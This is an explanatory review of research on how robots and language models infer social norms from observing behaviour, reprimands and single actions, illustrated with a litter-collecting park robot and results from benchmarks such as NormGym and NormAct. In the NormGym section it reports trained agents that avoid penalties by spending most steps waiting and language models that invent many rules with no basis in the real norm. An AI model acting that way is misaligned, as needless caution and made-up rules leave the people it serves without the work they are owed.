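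Using odds also means the robot doesn't have to choose between norms that lead to the same behaviour. If visitors could only put packets in the bin or drop them on the grass, "use the bin" and "don't drop packets" would predict the same actions, so the robot would give both the same odds and could follow either. In the researchers' simulations, the method needed fewer observations than earlier methods, though it used signs of disapproval as well as behaviour.

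Cranefield and colleagues still have to list every candidate norm in advance. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) removes this restriction with a grammar that can generate an unlimited number of norms. The program starts from a random norm, repeatedly changes part of it at random, and tends to keep the changes that explain the observations better. Every extra clause lowers a norm's prior probability, so the program favours "pick up litter" over "pick up litter, but you may leave fallen leaves", which requires the same behaviour. The method correctly identified the norm that a simulated robot arm was following as it cleared coloured blocks from a table. But the program was given the rate at which the robot broke the norm, which a robot in a park would have to estimate.

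Prohibitions are hard to detect by watching, because people comply with them by not doing something, and people leave most things undone for reasons unrelated to norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which reviews work on identifying norms, lists finding them without enforcement as a separate research question. Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that their method can mistake an action that people avoid because of its cost for a forbidden one. At the time, they had tested an implementation only in unpublished work, on a simulated road network where every driver obeyed the rules.

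### Learning several rules at once

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, a later paper by Tan and Ninell Oldenburg, describes a learner that assumes other agents are noisily rational and incur a penalty for breaking a rule. For each candidate rule, the learner calculates how the agents would plan if the rule were in force, and raises the rule's probability if that predicts their actions better. Actions that seem to go against an agent's own interests are the most informative.

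Suppose a visitor gains 1 in saved effort by dropping an empty packet and loses 1 by breaking a rule. Oldenburg and Tan's simulation uses the same values for an apple and a violation. With β = 1, he keeps the packet with probability 0.27 if there is no rule against dropping it, and 0.5 if there is. If the robot starts with a probability of 0.05 for the rule, as their learner does, seeing ten visitors keep their empty packets raises that probability to 0.96.

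Now suppose the packets are half full, so that dropping one also wastes crisps worth 3. Visitors keep them with probability 0.88 without a rule and 0.95 with one. Seeing ten visitors keep their packets now raises the probability of the rule only to 0.10, because most people would keep a half-full packet even without a rule. Oren and Meneguzzi's basic method would treat the two cases alike.

The simulated community grows apples beside a river that has to be kept clean. In the main test, three experienced agents followed five rules. One required agents in the cleaner role to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty, and another forbade taking apples from someone else's land. The learner watched them for 300 steps, considered 68 candidate rules, and accepted a rule when its probability reached 0.95. The table shows the learner's *precision* (the share of accepted rules that the experienced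 agents were following) and *recall* (the share of the experienced agents' rules that it accepted).

| Steps watched | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 150 | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| 225 | 0.34 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

By the end, the learner had found about four of the five real rules, but it had also accepted roughly nine false ones. Both numbers rose as it watched for longer.

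Some of the false rules were nearly the same as real ones, so a robot that learned them would do little harm. For example, if cleaners must clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty, they must also clean it when it is more than 40% dirty. The learner accepted overlapping rules like these because it updated its belief in each rule separately, so strong evidence for one did not reduce its belief in the other.

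Other false rules came from regularities in the environment. The agents kept the river fairly clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while it was more than 55% dirty, and concluded that moving was forbidden then. A robot in a park where the keeper empties the bins every morning might conclude that people mustn't walk past an overflowing bin. Nobody would notice the mistake until the keeper fell ill and the robot stopped in front of the first full bin.

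One rule required farmers to pay cleaners in apples. It was hard to follow because a farmer had to catch up with the cleaner first, so the learner tended to dismiss it, giving it an average probability of only 0.4 after 300 steps. Oldenburg and Tan conclude that a better learner should distinguish between failing to comply with a norm and not having one.

In principle, the learner could do this by accounting for how hard the norm is to follow. Suppose that in a park without bins, people walk past a packet with probability 0.9 if there is a norm and 0.95 if there isn't. Each person who walks past then lowers the odds of a norm by only about 5%, rather than by half. But the learner has to know that the park has no bins, and that this makes the norm harder to follow.

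The learner also assumes that everyone else knows the rules, so a tourist who drops a packet because he doesn't know the local norm would count as evidence against the norm as much as a regular visitor who drops one. The simulation is easier than a park in another way, because every agent gets the same reward from an apple. The learner therefore never had to tell a norm from an unusual taste, the problem Tan and Ong started with.

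### How norms survive a change of generation

If newcomers can learn norms by watching, a norm can outlive the people who first followed it. Oldenburg and Tan tested this in a simulation with six agents, two in each of three roles. Three of the original agents knew the five rules. When an agent died, a newcomer who didn't know the rules replaced it, and the simulation ran until the population had turned over more than once.

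Prohibitions survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations disappeared, and even a lifespan of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them, although learners in the earlier test had picked up most of them within 300. One reason is that the prohibitions applied to everyone, so a newcomer had five examples to follow. The obligations applied to particular roles, so a new cleaner could learn its duties only from the one other cleaner.

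How the agents handled uncertainty probably made this worse. Every ten steps, each agent chose again at random which rules to follow, favoring the more probable ones. An agent on its way to clean the river might therefore give up halfway, and anyone watching would see less evidence that cleaning was a duty. In another experiment, fulfilling the cleaning duties seemed to help the community more than following the rules against picking apples where few grew, so the population may have lost some of its most useful rules.

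In a park, a norm against dropping litter would be easier to pass on than a duty to pick it up. Anyone with an empty packet can be seen not dropping it, but people can be seen picking up litter only when they come across some. A duty that only the park keeper has would be the most easily lost, because a new keeper may have nobody to watch.

New norms also arose when Oldenburg and Tan put three learners together without any experienced agents. Each learner sometimes followed rules that it thought might be in force, and the others took this as evidence for those rules. The group came to agree on rules without punishing anyone, but only because the researchers had given the agents a motive to comply with whatever rules they inferred. Many of the rules were pointless, such as not moving while facing east. A group of litter robots that learned from one another might likewise settle on rules that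 no visitor had ever followed.

### Language models that watch a community

Language models don't need a list of candidate rules, since they can put a suspected norm into words. They are much worse at telling one person's habits from what everyone does. In *Reading the Room*, newcomers often copied members' quirks. One newcomer had to learn a norm that required only a certain symbol in each message, but it described the norm as also requiring a triangle, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish".

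The researchers then gave copying a downside by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving other members long-winded habits, such as beginning with a sonnet. Children copy fewer useless actions when copying has a downside, but the newcomers did not become more selective. In nearly all cases they got worse both at the task and at following the norm. However, the community had only two established members, so one member's habit was the behaviour of half the group. A larger community would have given the newcomers a better chance to tell the habit from the norm.

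The communities in *NormGym* are larger, with six to ten agents in simulated places such as a café or a clothing shop. A newcomer has 200 steps to discover one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as which door to use or how to queue, and then has to complete tasks without breaking it. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55.3% of tests. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. The best human attempts at a sample of 25 norms succeeded 88% of the time, though an average participant would presumably do worse.

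The models' beliefs improved most after they broke the norm themselves and were penalised, less after someone else did and was penalised, and hardly at all after they saw others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief after seeing other agents come closer 173 times without a penalty, and gave it up only after being penalised for one of its own moves. Human participants, by contrast, said that they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

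Further training a small model on some of the norms raised its success rate on other norms of the same kind from zero to 13.7% at best, but its beliefs still barely changed when it watched other agents.

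## Inferring a norm from how people react to violations

A robot learns little about a norm from watching people follow it, because many of them would have acted the same way without it. It learns more from a reprimand. If a man drops a crisp packet on the grass and a stranger tells him to pick it up, the robot has seen that someone objects and has a good idea of what they object to.

### Why one reprimand outweighs many tidy visitors

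Bayes' rule illustrates the difference. Suppose, as in the earlier example of waste paper on a street, that a visitor keeps his litter with probability 0.84 if there is a norm against dropping it and 0.68 if there isn't. Seeing one visitor keep his litter multiplies the odds of a norm by 0.84 / 0.68, or about 1.24.

Now suppose somebody drops a packet. If there is a norm, a bystander objects with probability 0.08, roughly the rate at which commuters challenged an experimenter who dropped rubbish in clean surroundings. If there is no norm, a bystander still objects with probability 0.002, perhaps because he is in a bad temper. A reprimand therefore multiplies the odds that there is a norm by 0.08 / 0.002, or 40. The robot would have to see 17 or 18 visitors keep their litter to get as much evidence. One reprimand raises a starting probability of 0.3 to 0.94.

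Silence is much weaker evidence than a reprimand. When nobody objects to a dropped packet, the odds that a norm exists fall by only about 8%, because bystanders usually say nothing even when there is one. With these numbers, about 45 dropped packets would have to pass without comment to cancel out one reprimand.

A reprimand also helps a learner detect prohibitions, which are hard to infer from compliance alone, because it suggests that something the offender did just before was forbidden. It helps separate norms from shared habits as well, since people don't scold someone for walking in the rain without an umbrella. Participants in Tan and Ong's experiment seem to have reasoned similarly, as they became surer of a norm when an onlooker objected.

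The robot should still consider who is objecting. If the packet lands in a man's lunch and he shouts, he may only be defending his lunch, and he would probably have shouted even if the park had no norm. The stranger on the bench had no personal stake, so her reaction, which social scientists call *third-party punishment*, is better evidence of a norm than retaliation by the person harmed.

### Working out which act was wrong

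Many sanctions don't name the offence. If a bystander only shakes her head at a man who has sat down, eaten a bag of crisps and dropped the packet, the robot has to work out which of these acts she objects to.

Suppose it has recorded 20 visits to the park. Ten ended with somebody sanctioning the visitor, and ten didn't.

| What the visitor did | Visits with a sanction | Visits without a sanction | Share that ended in a sanction |
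|---|---|---|---|
| Ate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 16, or 50% |
| Littered | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10, or 90% |

A robot that looked only at the visits that ended in a sanction would find eating almost as suspicious as littering. If it also looked at the other ten visits, it could see that eating made no difference, because half of the visits in which somebody ate ended in a sanction, the same proportion as for all visits. The two exceptions in the row for littering are not a serious problem. The litterer who escaped sanction may have been alone, and the visitor who was sanctioned without littering may have broken some other rule.

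Sanctions are much rarer in a real park. If the ten visits with a sanction were out of 1,000, and visitors ate and littered as often as before, a sanction would follow littering in only 9 of 108 cases, or 8%. A robot that expected a norm to produce sanctions most of the time would conclude that there was no norm against littering. It should compare the 8% with the overall sanction rate, which is 1%. The rate is still 1% when visitors eat, but about eight times as high when they litter.

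### An algorithm for finding prohibitions

Savarimuthu and colleagues turned the search for the offending act into an algorithm, which they describe in *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*. They tested it in a simulated park where software agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter. A few agents punish others by yelling or shaking their heads. Each agent follows the same procedure to find out what the punishers object to:

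1. It records what the agents around it do, and when.
2. It notices when one agent sanctions another.
3. It looks back at the last few things that happened between the two, typically three.
4. It counts how often each act, or sequence of acts, came before a sanction, and keeps the frequent ones as candidate norms.
5. It asks another agent whether a candidate really is a norm.
6. It repeats the search from time to time, and drops any norm for which it no longer finds evidence.

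The fourth step adapts a method that shops use to find patterns in their sales records, such as that people who buy nappies often buy beer. The researchers extended it to include repeated acts, because people in a park might tolerate one dropped packet but not two.

In one worked example, an agent has seen ten sanctions and looks at the three acts before each. Eating and littering both appear all ten times, and walking appears four times. Eating followed by littering appears ten times, and the reverse order appears five times. If the agent keeps everything that appears at least half the time, its four candidates are eating, littering, and the two in either order. Raising the threshold to 100% removes only littering followed by eating.

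The threshold can't separate eating from littering because the algorithm counts only what came before sanctions. Litter often comes from a meal, so eating precedes sanctions for littering almost as reliably as littering does. The agent could rule out eating as a violation by looking at people who ate, used a bin and weren't sanctioned, but the algorithm relies on the fifth step instead.

### Asking whether the norm is real

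The researchers give two reasons for an agent to watch people before asking about their norms, rather than just asking for a list. The list might be long and mostly irrelevant, whereas an agent with a few candidate norms can ask a precise question, such as whether littering is forbidden here. An agent that has seen some evidence for itself is also harder to mislead.

In the main test, the park had 100 agents: 50 that never littered, 46 that did, and 4 punishers, which also didn't litter. It took 91 steps for all the agents to identify the norm when they could ask only punishers to confirm it, but seven steps when they could ask any agent that had already identified it.

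The drawback of the faster method is that most confirmations come from agents repeating what they were told. Ten agents that confirm a norm may all have learned of it from one punisher, so a robot that treated them as ten independent sources would become too confident. Agents may also lie. The researchers suggest that an agent could test a candidate norm by breaking it and seeing whether anyone objects. For a robot in a park, that would mean dropping a packet in front of people, which would work but would require a robot meant to collect litter to drop some.

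In the simulation, one punisher acting on its own personal rule is enough to create a norm for everyone who watches. Bicchieri's account would also require shared expectations. If one irritable man shouted at everybody who ate in the park, a robot using the algorithm might conclude that the park forbids eating. To avoid this, it could check whether different people object to the same act. One objection from each of two people is better evidence of a norm than two from the same person, just as two people each picking up a packet are better evidence than one person picking up two.

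### When sanctions stop

Another experiment divided 50 agents among four communities. Two punishers objected to littering and two to eating, and all four wandered between the communities. The last punisher left one community at around step 463, and by step 560 no agent there had either norm. Some agents that knew the norms had moved away, and others had looked for sanctions again, found none and dropped the norms.

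On average, 77% of agents had identified the local norm when they remembered the norms of communities they had left, compared with 47% when they started afresh each time. But remembering a norm is useful only if it is still in force when the agent returns.

As the paper acknowledges, an agent that sees nobody punished for littering can't tell from that alone whether people have stopped caring about litter or everyone is following the norm. If everyone is following it, an agent that dropped the norm would start littering and have to relearn the norm from the first reprimand.

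A robot could avoid this by counting violations as well as sanctions. With the numbers used earlier, every dropped packet that nobody objects to lowers the odds of a norm by about 8%. If nobody drops a packet for a month, there was nothing to reprimand, so the lack of reprimands doesn't change the odds.

### Sanctions for something that did not happen

Obligations are harder to infer than prohibitions. Suppose the park has a norm of picking up litter, and a woman scolds a man who has just walked past a discarded packet. The robot saw him come in through the gate, pass the packet and keep walking. His offence was failing to pick it up, but he also didn't feed the ducks or climb a tree, so the robot can't easily tell which omission she is scolding him for.

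The same researchers wrote a second algorithm for this, which narrows down the omissions by looking at people who weren't sanctioned. They tested it in a simulated restaurant where waiters sometimes sanction customers who don't tip. A watching agent sorts the visits it has recorded by whether they included a sanction. It finds sequences of acts that are common before a sanction, such as paying and then leaving. It then searches the visits without a sanction for longer sequences that contain the same acts, and finds customers who pay, tip and leave. The extra act, tipping, is a candidate obligation, which the agent checks by asking somebody.

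This algorithm therefore makes the comparison that the one for prohibitions leaves out. To use it in a park, the robot would have to record a person coming across a packet as a separate event. The man who got scolded passed a packet and walked on, while others who passed one picked it up before walking on. If the robot recorded only people's movements, it would compare him mainly with visitors who never came across any litter and so didn't pick any up either.

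The simulation had 25 customers who tipped, 21 who didn't, and 4 waiters. In each condition, the researchers counted how often tipping was the only candidate norm in 20 attempts. The results depended heavily on how far back the agent looked.

| Events the agent looked back over | Tipping was the only candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 5 | 85% |

When the agent looked back over one event, it missed tipping in 30% of attempts and found it along with false candidates in another 65%. Looking back over ten events worked no better than looking back over five, because at most five events come before a sanction in this restaurant. People in a park do more things in a less predictable order, so a longer look back would also bring in irrelevant acts.

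The agents could also unlearn and relearn the obligation. The waiters stopped punishing at step 300, and all the agents had dropped the norm by step 500. Punishment resumed at step 600, but the last agent didn't relearn the norm until step 850.

Both algorithms require the agent to recognise sanctions. The researchers describe this as a difficult problem and assume that another part of the agent solves it. The sanction also has to come soon after the offence. If a speeding ticket arrives two days later, the offence may no longer be in the record. And if a neighbour quietly thinks less of somebody, there may be no visible reaction.

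### Normative competence

Gillian Hadfield and Barry Weingast's account of norms gives sanctions a central role. In 2026, Hadfield and two colleagues defined *normative competence* as the ability to detect sanctions, attribute them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust one's own behaviour accordingly, including what one sanctions in others. In *Alignment is social* (2025), Hadfield argues that machines should have this ability because what a society accepts keeps changing, and a machine with fixed values or rules would fall behind.

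*NormGym*, which Hadfield co-wrote, tests part of this ability. Many tests of social knowledge use norms that could have appeared in a language model's training data. NormGym avoids this by using 50 arbitrary norms of the kind researchers call "silly rules".

Sanctions are easy to detect here because a red cross appears on any agent that breaks the norm. The newcomer can only move in four directions or wait, so it cannot sanction others. The scores therefore reflect how well it works out which behaviour led to a sanction and adjusts its own behaviour. A litter robot would also need these two abilities first.

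The newcomer learns for 200 steps in a simulated café, where at least one other agent ignores the norm and so attracts sanctions. At each step, the newcomer can revise its written hypothesis about the norm. The researchers then freeze this hypothesis and give the newcomer six tests per norm, three in the café and three in a setting it hasn't seen, such as a library or a bank, for 300 tests in all. In each test, the newcomer has to reach a spot, such as a seat or the counter, and then leave without breaking the norm. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't pass just by heading straight for its goal.

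The norms fall into four families. The table shows the share of café tests each model passed. The last two columns show the shares for GPT-5.6 Sol when the researchers told it the norm, and for the best human attempt at each of 25 norms.

| Family and example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sol, told the norm | Best human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access: nobody may leave by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 36.1% | 100% | 100% |
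| Procedure: move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 0% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination: queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 37.5% | 91.7% | 88% |
| Allocation: people in orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom, blue by the right | 30.3% | 48.5% | 15.2% | 84.8% | 67% |
| All norms | 55.3% | 44.0% | 24.0% | 90.7% | 88% |

Four smaller open-weight models each passed at most 3.3% of the café tests. Claude Opus 5 passed 51.3% of the tests in unfamiliar places, nearly as high a share as in the café, so what it had learned wasn't mainly about the café's layout. Its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol comes almost entirely from the queue tests, and Sol did better on allocation. Each family has only 33 to 48 café tests, so small differences within a row mean little.

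The human figures are the best of about four attempts per norm, since fifty participants tried two norms each.

### Too many rules, or none

The researchers also trained a separate neural network for each norm, from scratch, by trial and error over a million steps. The better of two designs passed 12.7% of the café tests. Without penalties for violations or collisions, the networks completed nearly every task in the café and mostly ignored the norm. With penalties, they completed between 11% and 16% of their goals and spent more than half their steps waiting.

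Waiting was a way of avoiding penalties without knowing what they were for. A litter robot that learned the same way might respond to a few unexplained scoldings by parking at the gate, where it would avoid further scolding but pick up no litter.

Language models had a different problem in that they inferred too many rules. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final statements, 43% had no basis in the real norm, and another 29% just repeated its instructions. In one case, it correctly inferred that people queue in a line that bends to the left, but it also added a required way out and off-limits areas. GPT-5.6 Sol's statements were shorter, and 34% of its rules were at least partly correct. These figures are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol itself classified the rules.

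Following a false rule loses few points in NormGym. Breaking the real norm loses 20 points, while each extra step loses 0.1, so a four-step detour to obey a suspected rule is worthwhile if the rule has more than a 2% chance of being real. The main score doesn't count detours if the newcomer still completes its task. Needless caution would be a bigger problem in a park, where a robot that avoided half the paths would leave litter on them.

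The stronger models' stated beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then levelled off, even though the models kept breaking the norm and receiving penalties. As the last section described, they learned mainly from their own penalties and much less from seeing other agents receive them.

The set-up may explain part of this difference. According to the paper's appendix, the model gets a record of its last ten steps, including whether it was sanctioned. Sanctions on others appear as crosses in the current picture, so if the model misses one, it may have no written record of it later. Human participants, who reported relying more on watching, presumably noticed the crosses more easily.

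A robot that learns only from its own violations has to break each norm at least once. Outside a simulation, even the first violation could harm what the norm protects, such as a nesting swan that people are supposed to keep away from. If the robot could learn from a reprimand given to someone else, it would not need to break the norm itself.

### What training improves

To test whether a model can learn this skill, the researchers used four kinds of exercise to train a small one, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms, then tested it on the other 17. The table gives the model's accuracy on each kind of exercise before and after training, for norms it hadn't trained on, and its success in the full café test after training. Without training, it passed none of the full tests.

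| Exercise | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Passed the full test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose the best permitted move | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0% |
| Both choosing and judging | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model got much better at the exercises but only slightly better at the task they were meant to prepare it for. Its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from little better than guessing to 80%, but this exercise alone made no difference to its results on the full test. Even the best result was only 13.7%, or seven tests out of 51.

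One likely reason is that the exercises leave out much of what the full test requires. They give the model a history of the episode, including where everyone moved and who received a sanction, and ask for a single answer. Two of them use only moments from step 50 onwards, when there is usually enough evidence to identify the norm. In the full test, the model has to collect that evidence itself, keep track of it and act on it over many steps. A larger model might benefit more from the same training, but the experiment didn't test one.

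Inferring a norm is also easier in NormGym than in a real park. The neighbours are scripts on a small grid, the norm never changes, and every violation draws an immediate and visible sanction. In contrast, most of the commuters who watched an experimenter drop rubbish said nothing.

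## Inferring a norm from a single act

People in a park rarely reprimand each other. The robot sees a woman pick up a crisp packet while the people on the benches carry on talking, and it gets no other evidence. In the earlier calculation, this one act raised the probability of a norm from 0.3 to 0.61, but only because the robot had assumed that few people enjoy picking up litter. With different assumptions, the same act could have left the probability almost unchanged.

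What an observer can learn from one act therefore depends mostly on what it already believed. Young children seem to expect that when adults do something odd on purpose, they are following a rule. Training on human text and video exposes models to thousands of specific rules, probably including the one about litter.

### What three-year-olds made of one odd action

Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, tested whether children would infer a norm from an action nobody had described as a rule. An adult took an unfamiliar object and a makeshift tool out of a bag, laughed in surprise and did something simple with them, such as pushing the object forward with the flat end of a piece of wood. After the child had a turn, a polar-bear puppet that had been "asleep" during the demonstration moved the object forward differently, by laying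 the wood on top of it, and the researchers recorded whether the child protested.

Two experiments each included 48 three-year-olds, with 16 in each of three conditions. In the first condition, an adult made eye contact, said "Look!" and showed the child an action. In the second, a stranger working at another table did the same action on purpose but ignored the child. In the third, the stranger did it by accident and said "Oops!"

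The second experiment gave children fewer hints that there might be a right way to do the act. The adult now used junk, such as a piece of bark or a damaged snail shell, taken from a rubbish bag instead of her own bag. The table shows the average number of tasks, out of four, in which a child protested.

| What the adult did | First experiment | Second experiment, with junk |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the child the action | 1.56 | 0.94 |
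| Acted on purpose but ignored the child | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Acted by accident | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In both experiments, children protested significantly more after deliberate actions than after accidents. Teaching made no significant difference, although with groups of 16 the experiments could easily have missed a modest one. All the children had practised correcting the puppet in a warm-up, but the accidents help to rule out habit as the explanation for their protests. Every child saw the same movement with the same result, so if they had just got used to correcting the puppet, they would have protested as often after an accident.

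Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the children inferred what everyone ought to do from what one person did, the step Hume warned about. The children in the second experiment were also wrong, because the adult had visibly made up the action on the spot.

Even in the condition with the most protests, though, children protested in fewer than half of the tasks, perhaps because some were too shy. The researchers also counted protests without words like "should" or "wrong", such as telling the adult that the puppet was doing it differently. Some of these children may have been surprised by the puppet without thinking it had broken a rule.

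Schmidt and colleagues doubt that children read a norm into every deliberate act. The actions in these experiments had no obvious purpose, unlike putting a packet in a bin. If the woman taps the lid twice before putting the packet in, a three-year-old whose parents have never mentioned litter might be more likely to correct the next visitor for skipping the taps than for ignoring a packet.

### Causes, customs and slips

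Psychologists call it *over-imitation* when someone copies steps that plainly do nothing, as the children and adults with the puzzle boxes did. They disagree about why people do this. A child may think a useless step somehow helps open the box, because an adult who knows the box wouldn't bother with it otherwise. Or the child may think the step is simply part of how people open the box.

The two explanations would lead a robot to behave differently. If it inferred that tapping helped open the lid, perhaps by freeing a sticky hinge, it would stop once it found that the lid opened without tapping. If it inferred that tapping was a custom, it would keep doing it and might expect other visitors to tap too.

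Evidence supports both explanations. Rizvanović (2025), in *Understanding overimitation in social interaction*, notes that children are more likely to leave out a useless step if it doesn't touch the object they are trying to open, presumably because they can't see how it could have any effect. That suggests they are thinking about causes. But according to Blake, Corbit and colleagues (2016), in *Give as I give*, children also copy more closely when an adult presents a task as a convention, by saying "Everyone does it like this" rather than "I am going to make a necklace".

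The puppet experiments support the idea that children see the adult's actions as customs. The puppet got the same result as the adult, so a child who cared only about causes had little reason to object. But the experiments don't show that children think the same way about puzzle boxes, and a child could well think that one useless step helps produce the result and that another is a custom.

Rizvanović supports the finding about accidents, reporting that young children routinely leave out actions that seem accidental. A deliberate act, unlike a slip, shows that somebody thought it worth doing. If the woman's sleeve knocks the lid as she drops the packet in, the robot shouldn't learn to knock it.

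The evidence for other influences on copying is less consistent. In Rizvanović's own experiments, adults expected people to copy an action more faithfully if two people had performed it together. But children aged three to six who watched such actions did not copy the useless steps significantly more often than after watching one person. In another experiment, girls copied more faithfully when they expected to teach somebody else, but boys did not. That difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Over-imitation may also not be universal. Blake and colleagues mention a study that found very little imitation among children of the Aka, hunter-gatherers in the Central African Republic.

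Whether it is reasonable to infer a norm from one odd act depends on what share of odd acts are customs. As a made-up example, suppose six in ten of the deliberate but apparently pointless acts a child sees are customs, such as clinking glasses, and the rest are personal quirks. When she sees one person do a new act of this kind once, she should think it is a custom with probability 0.6, a figure that comes entirely from the other acts she has seen.

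A robot could estimate such a proportion from data in the same way. It would then interpret most odd acts correctly, but it would mistake the woman's private habit of tapping the lid for a norm unless it kept watching to see whether anyone else did it.

### Choosing among norms the robot already knows

If a norm is common, a robot controlled by a model trained on human text and video only has to *recognise* it, which means working out which of the norms it has already learned applies. A robot that has never come across the norm has the harder task of *acquiring* it, or working out from the evidence what the norm is. The arbitrary norms in *NormGym* test acquisition, and even the best model succeeded only about half the time.

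Models have already learned many common norms. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) asked models questions about norms in short stories. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, both older models, answered more than 96% correctly when the stories were in text.

With this knowledge, one demonstration can be enough. Suppose a robot arrives in a park abroad and knows of three possible arrangements for litter. Visitors put it in the bins (probability 0.6), take it home (0.3), or leave it for the sweepers (0.1). A man standing right beside a bin finishes his crisps and puts the packet in his pocket. He would do this with probability 0.9 if people here take their litter home, and 0.05 under either of the other arrangements. The probability that people take litter home is now

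$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.05} \approx 0.89$$

The robot already knew what taking litter home involves, and that it applies to drinks cans as well as crisp packets. The man only showed it which arrangement this park has. The simulated learner in the apple-growing community, by contrast, had to watch for hundreds of steps.

### How well models judge what they see

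The robot also has to recognise norms in what its cameras show, which is harder than answering questions about a story. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,853 questions about videos filmed from a participant's point of view. For each question, a model chooses the most appropriate of five possible next actions, selects the best justification for it, and marks which of the five would be acceptable at all. In many of the scenes, norms conflict. In one, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, so the norm of helping others conflicts with the norm of keeping a safe distance.

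The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose both the right action and the right justification 53.7% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. Always giving the same answer would have scored 25.3%. When the researchers examined the models' reasoning on 100 of the questions, they found that more than 70% of the errors came from faulty reasoning about norms and fewer than a quarter from misperceiving the scene. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

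*RobotEQ-Video* (Che, Lian and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on over 2,000 real and computer-generated videos that show a scene as a robot would see it. The model judges whether each of several actions would be appropriate for the robot. The best of 48 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 79.5 on an average of four measures of accuracy and agreement with human judges, compared with 86.9 for people.

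The gap between people and the best model is much smaller here than in EgoNormia, but the questions are easier. Each has only two answers, and the researchers removed the actions that their human judges disagreed about. The two results therefore don't show how much models improved in between.

Che and colleagues also found that people judged actions better after watching the whole video than after seeing a single frame. A picture of a hand holding a crisp packet just above the grass, for example, doesn't show whether the person is picking it up or dropping it.

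### Knowing a norm without noticing that it applies

Both tests ask the model directly what would be appropriate, but nobody asks a robot this while it is running an errand. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore gave models ordinary tasks in 550 simulated scenes without mentioning the relevant norm. For example, a model might have to mop a floor, where the unstated norm is to put the mop back afterwards.

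GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro completed 67.4% of the tasks on average but followed the norm in only 24.7%. There is no human score for comparison, but the researchers checked that every task could be completed while following the norm. A broad reminder, such as "Please follow traffic rules", raised the share that followed the norm to 43.9%. Since the reminder didn't state the rule, the models must often have known it and failed to apply it.

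The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro other kinds of help as well.

| Help added to the task | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| A broad reminder | 43.5% | 43.5% |
| A small model's account of the scene and the likely norm | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| A person's description of the relevant facts | 67.1% | 50.2% |
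| The rule itself | 70.4% | 59.6% |

Describing the relevant facts worked nearly as well as stating the rule, at least for following the norm, while general norms from a database barely helped. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty is noticing which details of a scene matter. But they didn't separately check whether the retrieved norms were relevant. Some of the descriptions also contained more than facts. The one for a scene with an open bedroom door included an instruction to consider whether to go in.

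The models also had particular trouble with norms about what to do after a task. Without help, none of them ever put the mop back or washed a bowl they had used. They may have taken the instruction literally and stopped when they had done what it asked. But even when the researchers stated the rule, the models put the mop back only half the time.

A robot crossing the park on an errand could similarly know about litter and still pass a packet without applying the norm. Seeing the woman pick one up might remind it of the norm, much as seeing the accomplice pick up a fast-food bag reminded drivers of a norm they already held. This is a guess, because Zhao and colleagues tried only written help.

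### Taking someone else's action for one's own

Watching someone can also lead a model to choose the wrong action. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EgoGapBench*, showed models photographs of several people and asked what someone at the camera's position should do next. In one photograph, taken from behind home plate at a baseball game, the right answer was to lean forward and judge the pitch, as an umpire would. Qwen3.5 chose to hold the bat ready, as the batter in the picture was doing.

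The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 66.1% of the 1,000 questions correctly, while one person who tried 200 of them got 94.5% right. GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% when the right answer was to watch or wait, but only 50.9% when it was to take action. The researchers also took some questions from EgoNormia and added an option describing what somebody in the scene was already doing, which cut Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by nearly half.

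Jung and colleagues chose scenes in which only one person can do each job, so copying is always wrong. Copying is often fine when people are picking up litter in a park, because there is plenty for everyone to pick up. But if the woman is already bending down for a packet, the robot would be more useful holding a sack open than reaching for it too.

### Mistaking a local custom for a familiar norm

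Prior knowledge is most likely to mislead a robot when a local custom resembles a norm it has already learned. Suppose visitors to a park leave their returnable bottles beside the bin so that a man who lives on the deposits doesn't have to search through the rubbish. The robot sees a woman leave a bottle there. It has learned that litter belongs in bins, so it infers that she was careless and puts the bottle in the bin. That norm doesn't apply to returnable bottles in this park, and the man loses the deposit.

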